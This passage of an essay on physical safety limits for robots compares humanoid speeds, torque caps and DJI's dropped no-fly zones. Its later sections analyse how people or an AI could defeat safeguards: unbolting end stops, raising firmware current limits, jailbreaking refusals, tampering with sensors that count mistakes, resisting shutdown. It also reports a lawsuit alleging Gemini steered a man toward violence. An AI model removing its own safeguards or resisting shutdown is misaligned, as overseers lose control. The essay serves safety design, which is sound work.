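Russ Tedrake, also of MIT, disagrees that hardware is the main obstacle. He told Quanta Magazine that today's robots are very capable when a person controls them remotely, so they need better control. If he is right, poor control limits the useful work of many household robots more than weaker motors would. When the magazine asked Hurst and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, whether Digit and Atlas could handle any door or staircase, neither would say yes.

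### Faster and stronger humanoids

Humanoids have become much faster since Musk promised in 2021 that people could outrun the Tesla Bot and probably overpower it. The table compares that promise with later figures from makers and the press. The energies are calculated from the masses and speeds.

| | Mass | Top speed | Load | Energy at top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Bot, 2021 targets | 57 kg | 2.2 m/s | 20 kg carried, 68 kg deadlifted | 142 J |
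| Optimus, third generation | 57 kg | 3.3 m/s | Not stated | 317 J |
| NEO | 30 kg | 6.2 m/s | 25 kg carried, 70 kg lifted | 575 J |
| MirrorMe's Bolt | 75 kg | 11 m/s | Not stated | About 4,500 J |

The Optimus figures come from MeteoWeb and are provisional. iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides* (2026) reported in October that Tesla had not yet shown the latest version in public. The figures for Bolt, a humanoid from the Chinese company MirrorMe, come from OhMyGeek!'s *Los robots Tiangong bajan de los nueve segundos en los 100 metros* (2026).

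Strength has grown less than speed, at least compared with Tesla's original targets. Boston Dynamics rates its electric Atlas, which weighs 90 kg, to lift 50 kg for short periods and 30 kg for sustained ones. But buyers can now order a robot that lifts as much as the one Tesla was still planning in 2021.

The fastest humanoid robots can outrun any person over 100 m. On 26 August 2026, Tiangong Ultra, built by X-Humanoid of Beijing, won the 100 m final at the World Humanoid Robot Games in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026) and Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) both report this time. According to BGR, the robot had needed 21.50 seconds a year earlier.

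People could not tire such robots out either. The winning robot ran 1,500 m in 2 minutes 21.64 seconds, more than a minute faster than the human record. In April, a humanoid from the Chinese company Honor had run a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, nearly seven minutes faster than the human record, as Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports.

Tiangong Ultra averaged 11.6 m/s in the final. At that speed, it would catch a fit person running at 6 m/s with a 10 m head start in less than two seconds. The same person could easily outrun the Tesla Bot at its planned speed of 2.2 m/s.

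Racing robots are a poor guide to the machines people will meet at work or at home. X-Humanoid told Global Times that it designed Tiangong Ultra specifically for track and field, with upgraded joints and a lighter structure (*Chinese humanoid robot Tiangong breaks 100m record again with 8.86-second sprint*). The robots also stopped badly. The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026) reports that in an early heat Tiangong hit the mat beyond the finish line and stumbled into the crowd. A bystander in the path of a fast robot is in more danger because it can't stop quickly than because it might chase them. Even with perfect control and good grip (a friction coefficient of 0.7), a robot running at 11.6 m/s needs almost 10 m to stop.

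For now, a person fleeing a robot might do better to close a door behind them than to run. But that protection depends on the robot being bad at opening doors, and a software update could change that. A maker who wants people to be able to outrun a robot has to build a speed limit into its legs or wheels, for example with a gear ratio that keeps it below 2 m/s whatever its software commands.

A household robot would lose little from such a speed limit. Crossing a 6 m room takes 4.3 seconds at 1.4 m/s and about 1 second at 6.2 m/s, and few chores need the extra speed. The limit is easier to build into a wheeled robot than a two-legged one, which has to move its feet quickly to recover from a stumble.

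### Which jobs a weak robot can do

The loads and forces in this table are rough estimates, but they differ so much between jobs that no single answer to the objection fits every job.

| Job | Typical load or force | What a weaker robot loses |
|---|---|---|
| Toy or companion | Less than 0.5 kg | Almost nothing |
| Folding clothes, wiping a table | 5 to 20 N | Some speed |
| Putting away shopping | Up to 8 kg | Full bags, though it can carry single items |
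| Moving warehouse crates | 15 to 25 kg | Most of the job |
| Lifting a patient | 50 to 100 kg | The whole job |
| Dragging an unconscious adult to safety | About 400 N | The whole job |

Toys and companion robots lose the least useful work when they are made weaker, because people buy them for conversation or amusement. Robots that do light housework also lose little. Even Sprout's arms, which can hold about 1 kg indefinitely, are strong enough for cups, plates and most clothes.

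A household robot may end up stronger than its chores require because its maker also wants to sell it to factories. Lambert reports that Tesla will offer Optimus to outside companies first, for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work. Musk has since said that Optimus could begin reaching homes in about a year, according to Infobae's report on Tesla's December 2026 shareholder meeting, *Elon Musk quiere que Tesla fabrique un Cybercab cada 10 segundos* (2026). If Tesla sells the same body to factories and homes, families will get a robot built for factory loads to do chores that mostly involve lifting a few kilograms.

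In warehouses, wheels can replace some of the missing strength. A 100 kg trolley on a smooth floor may need a push of only about 20 N, which a weak robot can provide. But at 1 m/s the trolley has 50 J of kinetic energy, and the robot can't stop it quickly. If the robot pulls back with 20 N and friction provides another 20 N, the trolley rolls on for 1.25 m. Somebody also has to load the trolley. Splitting a 20 kg load into four 5 kg loads avoids heavy lifting but requires four trips, and many goods can't be split.

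A robot too weak to lift a patient can still help if a hoist does the lifting. American safety guidance advises carers not to lift more than 35 lb (16 kg) of a patient's weight by hand, so a robot no stronger than a person adds little when it has to do the lifting itself. In 2015 the Japanese research institute RIKEN presented Robear, an experimental robot that could lift a patient out of bed. It had low gear ratios so that its joints could yield when pushed, but it weighed 140 kg. A hospital can instead use a ceiling hoist, which is strong but moves slowly along a fixed track, and have a weaker robot fit the sling. The robot then needs only enough strength to turn the patient gently, although the hoist could still drop or trap someone.

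Rescuers can seldom install a hoist or divide the load, so a robot that has to drag people out or move rubble must be strong. People near it then have to rely for safety on restraints such as those planned for ThreeHalves, or on software. They may also accept more risk than a family would at home, because someone trapped in a burning building could die if the robot is too weak to reach them.

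## Whether people or the AI itself can get round each kind of limit

People may have reasons to remove the restraints or software limits on a strong robot. The owner of a packing arm may want it to work faster, a manufacturer may drop a limit that annoys customers, and an intruder may want to do harm. The AI that controls the robot could also treat a limit as an obstacle to finishing its task.

The table below lists the main limits and how people could lift them. It assumes that the robots are online and accept remote updates.

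| Limit | Who could lift it | Physical access needed? | Whole fleet at once? | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small motor, low weight | Anyone with tools and the right parts | Yes | No | Probably, because the robot looks or weighs different |
| Fence, end stop, tether | Owner, worker or intruder with tools | Yes | No | Yes, if somebody inspects it |
| Wired emergency stop | Someone who understands the wiring | Yes | No | Perhaps only when the button fails |
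| Torque limit in firmware | Maker, owner with a service password, intruder | No | Yes | Perhaps only when the robot pushes too hard |
| Safety-rated speed limit | Maker, owner with a password, intruder who gets past its protection | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Yes, if the controller logs changes and somebody reads the log |
| Safety filter, no-go zone | Maker, intruder | No | Yes | Only if the maker announces it or somebody checks the software |
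| The AI model's refusal | Anyone who can give the robot instructions; a maker or intruder who changes the model | No | Yes, by changing the model | Perhaps only from what the robot does |

An AI that can write to the robot's settings could change the software limits. If the robot has capable hands, the AI might also be able to remove some of the physical ones.

The fleet column matters most for household robots. Suppose a maker has sold 10,000 of them. A software update could reach them overnight, but if a technician needs an hour to change a motor in each, fifty technicians working eight hours a day would need 25 working days, plus travelling time and 10,000 new motors.

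Security researchers have found flaws in commercial robots that could let outsiders take control of them. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes how someone remotely accessed thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000.

Physical limits are slow to correct, because a maker that discovers its motors are too strong has to recall the robots or send technicians to fix them.

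A model's refusal is the easiest limit to get round, because a user may only need to find the right words. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, note that commercially available robots such as AI-controlled quadrupeds have inherited this weakness from language models. An owner with a copy of the model can sometimes undo its safety training. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects makers to store models on the robots to avoid delays and lost connections, and warns that this will make the models harder to secure. Keeping the model on the maker's servers lets the maker watch for misuse, but anyone who breaks into those servers could reach every robot.

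### Torque limits that are only settings

The current cap that makes a strong motor seem weak is often a setting in firmware, the program stored in a device such as a motor drive. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to the current through it:

τ = ki,

where i is the current and k depends on the motor's magnets and windings. If k is 0.1 N m per ampere, the coffee arm's motor needs 2 A to produce 0.2 N m. With the 100:1 gear, the arm then presses with 40 N at its tip.

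Suppose the drive can supply 6 A and the firmware caps it at 2 A. Changing that one number to 6 A triples the force to 120 N. The windings then give off nine times as much heat, because heat grows with the square of the current. The motor may soon burn out, but it could injure someone first.

The designer can make the same limit physical by choosing a motor with more electrical resistance. A 24 V battery can push only 2 A through a stalled 12-ohm motor, whatever the firmware allows. But such a motor loses torque as it speeds up. The coffee arm could move its tip at no more than about 0.9 m/s while holding up its own weight, which is still fast enough for serving coffee.

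A buyer can find out which kind of limit a robot has by asking how hard it could push at full battery voltage with the firmware cap removed. For example, a buyer can't infer from Sprout's 12 N software limit how hard its fingers could press after a fault or an attack.

### DJI's no-fly zones

A company can completely withdraw a software limit, as the drone maker DJI did with GEO. This system, introduced in 2013, used satellite positioning to keep drones away from places such as airports and prisons. To fly in a no-fly zone, a pilot had to apply to DJI for an unlocking licence and wait for a manual review.

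DJI has since replaced these zones with "Enhanced Warning Zones". The app warns pilots near restricted airspace, and they decide whether to continue. DJI (2025) gives the dates for Europe and the United States, and a later announcement from DJI (2025) covers the rest of the world.

| Date | Where warnings replaced no-fly zones |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | The UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany |
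| June 2024 | Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg |
| January 2025 | The United States (from 13 January) and the remaining EU countries |
| From 17 November 2025 | All remaining markets, in stages |

DJI stopped blocking drone flights in places including airports, power plants and the White House, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*. American pilots received the change by pressing "Update" in their flight app. Flying in these places without permission remains illegal.

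DJI had reasonable grounds for the change. Regulators had never required the system, and its zones around airports did not always match the official American ones. Police and rescue teams sometimes had official permission to fly but still had to wait for DJI's licence. DJI also reports no evidence of increased risk after the European change, although it published no figures with that claim. The company calls GEO an educational tool that was never meant for enforcement, but that is hard to reconcile with the system blocking flights until DJI approved them.

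The change may have been sensible, but it shows that one company could remove a safeguard from drones it had already sold, without the agreement of the airports and prisons it protected. An update could not make DJI's 249 g Mavic Mini weigh 900 g, but it might make the drone faster if the motors and propellers allow it. At 25 m/s instead of 19 m/s, a 249 g drone has 78 J of kinetic energy instead of 45 J.

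### Rules against tampering and remote control

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has a section headed "Protection against corruption", which refers to the corruption of software and data.

Under this section, connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the safety-critical software and data and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not. An owner could then find out that someone had raised a torque limit, but only if the owner or an inspector checked the record.

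The United States has focused on where robots are made. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most electronic devices before they can be sold, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), new foreign models can generally no longer be authorised. Shops may still sell models that are already authorised, owners may keep their robots, and the listing does not restrict what the federal government buys.

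The measure applies to every foreign country, although press reports described it as a restriction on Chinese robots. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that China is widely understood to be the target. The Department of War can exempt particular devices.

According to the FCC's notice (2026), the government fears that foreign actors could use the robots to spy on Americans, or could "remotely commandeer" the robots. The definition of an advanced robotic device reflects this concern. According to the National Law Review, a device must be mobile, weigh more than 4.4 lb (2 kg) together with its docking station, and have environmental sensors, a network connection and software that controls functions such as navigation. This covers robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers but not fixed industrial arms, most of which are far stronger.

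A mobile robot with no network connection falls outside the definition, and nobody could hijack a fleet of such robots over the internet. But their owners couldn't update them remotely, so every security fix would require a visit.

Robots already authorised may continue to receive updates that protect consumers until at least 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. If the updates ended then, nobody would maintain the software limits on some owners' robots, but a weak motor would still limit a robot's strength.

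### Could a robot remove its own safeguards?

So far, a person rather than the robot has lifted the limit. When Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson launched Convergent Robotics, a research organisation for physical AI safety, in 2026, they considered whether the robot could lift the limit itself.

An AI with physical access to its own hardware may be able to modify it and remove its guardrails, which could make safety mechanisms mounted on the robot much harder to protect. The AI might also tamper with whatever measures its success, for example by covering a sensor that counts its mistakes. In the extreme case, robots would build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves, and a limit that the original designer built into the first robot might be missing from the next.

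An AI would not need to be hostile to remove a physical limit. If an end stop keeps an arm from reaching the last box on a shelf, unbolting the stop would let it finish the job. In some software experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether a robot would remove its own physical safeguards. Alt and colleagues present their list of risks as current intuitions.

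We can at least work out what a robot would need to get round each limit. For the table, we assume the robot has two capable hands and an AI that knows what the safeguard does.

| Limit | What the robot would need |
|---|---|
| Tether | A cutting tool |
| End stop | A spanner and enough leverage |
| Wired emergency stop | A piece of wire; simply cutting the circuit would stop the robot |
| Brake that has already closed | Help from outside, because the robot cannot move the joint |
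| Weak motor | A stronger motor, a drive to power it and a mounting that fits |
| Small battery | A bigger battery or a way to recharge |
| Low weight or short reach | A heavy or long object to hold |

A robot with one arm cannot reach every part of itself. Its hand is always a forearm's length from its elbow, so the two-link version of the coffee arm could not touch an end stop at the elbow without a tool about 25 cm long. A second arm or a second robot could reach the stop.

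Weakness gives some protection against this kind of tampering. Mechanics tighten a typical 8 mm steel bolt to about 25 N m. The coffee arm produces only 12 N m when it pushes with 40 N on a 0.3 m spanner. But if it slides a pipe over the handle to lengthen the spanner to 0.7 m, it produces 28 N m and the bolt may turn. Welding the end stop in place, or putting it inside the limb, would make it much harder to remove.

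Fitting a stronger motor takes more work because the robot has to obtain one. An AI with internet access and a means of payment could order the motor, but someone might question the delivery. The robot would then have to take one arm apart with the other. The Physical AI Safety Institute puts typical success rates for robot foundation models at 80 to 90% in controlled tests. If replacing a motor took 20 steps and the robot succeeded at each of them 90% of the time, it would complete all 20 without a mistake in about 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰). The replacement will become easier as robots become more skilful.

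Raising a motor's current limit in firmware takes no dexterity, so an AI seeking more strength would probably try that first. Makers can prevent the AI from changing such settings by storing them on a separate processor that accepts no commands from the main computer, or on a chip that nobody can update.

A robot can get round limits on its weight and reach without altering its body. If the coffee arm picks up a 1 m broom handle, it can reach 1.5 m instead of 0.5 m. At the same joint speed, the end of the handle moves three times as fast as the hand, although it pushes with only 13 N. A weak robot can also operate a powerful machine, since pressing the start button of a hydraulic press takes a few newtons. Makers of dangerous equipment may therefore have to consider robots as possible users.

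Some ordinary safety rules assume that only people can undo a precaution. The European Union requires machines to have a device that disconnects them from all energy sources, and the device must be lockable if reconnection could endanger someone. For plug-in machines, removing the plug is sufficient if the operator can check that it stays out. This works well for a saw, but a robot with hands could put the plug back in when the operator left the room. A padlocked switch would be safer, with the key kept where the robot cannot get it.

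### Many weak robots

Limits on a single robot do not limit what a group of robots can do. Ten coffee arms pressing with 40 N each could apply 400 N, roughly the force needed to drag an unconscious adult. If two robots each pressed on someone's chest with 100 N, each would stay below ISO's limit of 140 N for sustained contact, but the person would feel 200 N.

Robots can combine sustained forces more easily than blows. Two blows produce a larger peak force only if they land within a few hundredths of a second of each other, but robots that hold someone down or block a door hardly need to coordinate their timing. A group of robots can also do harm without intending to. Perlo and colleagues describe a hypothetical swarm that gets stuck in a physical jam and runs people over while trying to free itself.

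Only a few robots can crowd around one person, so the objection is more serious for robots in different places. If a malicious update made 10,000 household robots each switch on a stove and walk away, their weak arms would make no difference to the fires.

A maker can reduce this risk through software by giving each robot its own security keys, so that breaking into one does not give access to the rest, and by sending updates to a few hundred robots before the others. It could also reduce the risk physically by selling fewer robots or leaving out the radio.

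### Acting without a body

An AI may also cause physical harm through other people's machines or by persuading someone to act. The Physical AI Safety Institute cites a lawsuit against Google over its chatbot Gemini as an example of persuasion, and notes that the case is in litigation.

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, came to believe that Gemini was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami airport, according to a lawsuit his father filed against Google in March 2026. WTOP News' *Lawsuit alleges Google's Gemini guided man to consider 'mass casualty' event* (2026) reports the allegation that Gemini guided him towards staging a "catastrophic accident" near the airport and destroying all records and witnesses. He went there with knives in late September 2025 to intercept a truck, which never appeared, and killed himself a few days later. Google responded that it designed Gemini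 not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that the chatbot had told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline.

The Institute argues that an AI without a body has to persuade a human before it can do this kind of harm, and that a robot would remove that obstacle. The case supports this less than it first seems to. According to the plaintiff, the attack failed because there was no truck, which would have stopped a robot too. If the allegations are true, the case is better evidence that a chatbot with no body can influence a vulnerable person.

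Physical limits on robots do nothing to block that route or to stop an AI from sending commands to a connected lock or vehicle. The only physical safeguard there is to disconnect the AI from the network, which makes it much less useful.

### Delay, and Bostrom's distinction

Supporters of physical limits can reply that a limit can be useful even if it can be beaten. If a robot needs several days to obtain a motor, or an AI has to talk a person into helping, people have more chances to notice and intervene. A weak robot that starts behaving dangerously may also do less damage before someone shuts it down.

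The delay is only useful if people can react within it. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down a fleet may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. If those visits take weeks, slowing each robot by a few minutes achieves little. Limiting the energy supply could achieve more, because a robot that runs for eight hours and cannot connect itself to a charger will stop within a working day, even if nobody can reach it over the network. The drawback is that its owner has to plug it in every day.

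In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Capability control includes boxing, such as fences and disconnected networks, and tripwires, which are monitors that shut the system down when they detect something dangerous. Training a model to refuse harmful tasks is a form of motivation selection.

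Weak motors are a form of capability control, but they differ from what Bostrom calls stunting, which means restricting an AI's intelligence or the information it can use. Putting an AI in a weak robot doesn't make it less intelligent, and it can still plan, persuade people and order parts.

Bostrom regards capability control as a temporary and auxiliary measure at best, because a sufficiently intelligent system may eventually get round it. He was writing about AI far more capable than people, and today's robots would struggle to change their own motors. For robots with better hands, whether an end stop stays in place will depend partly on the AI's goals.
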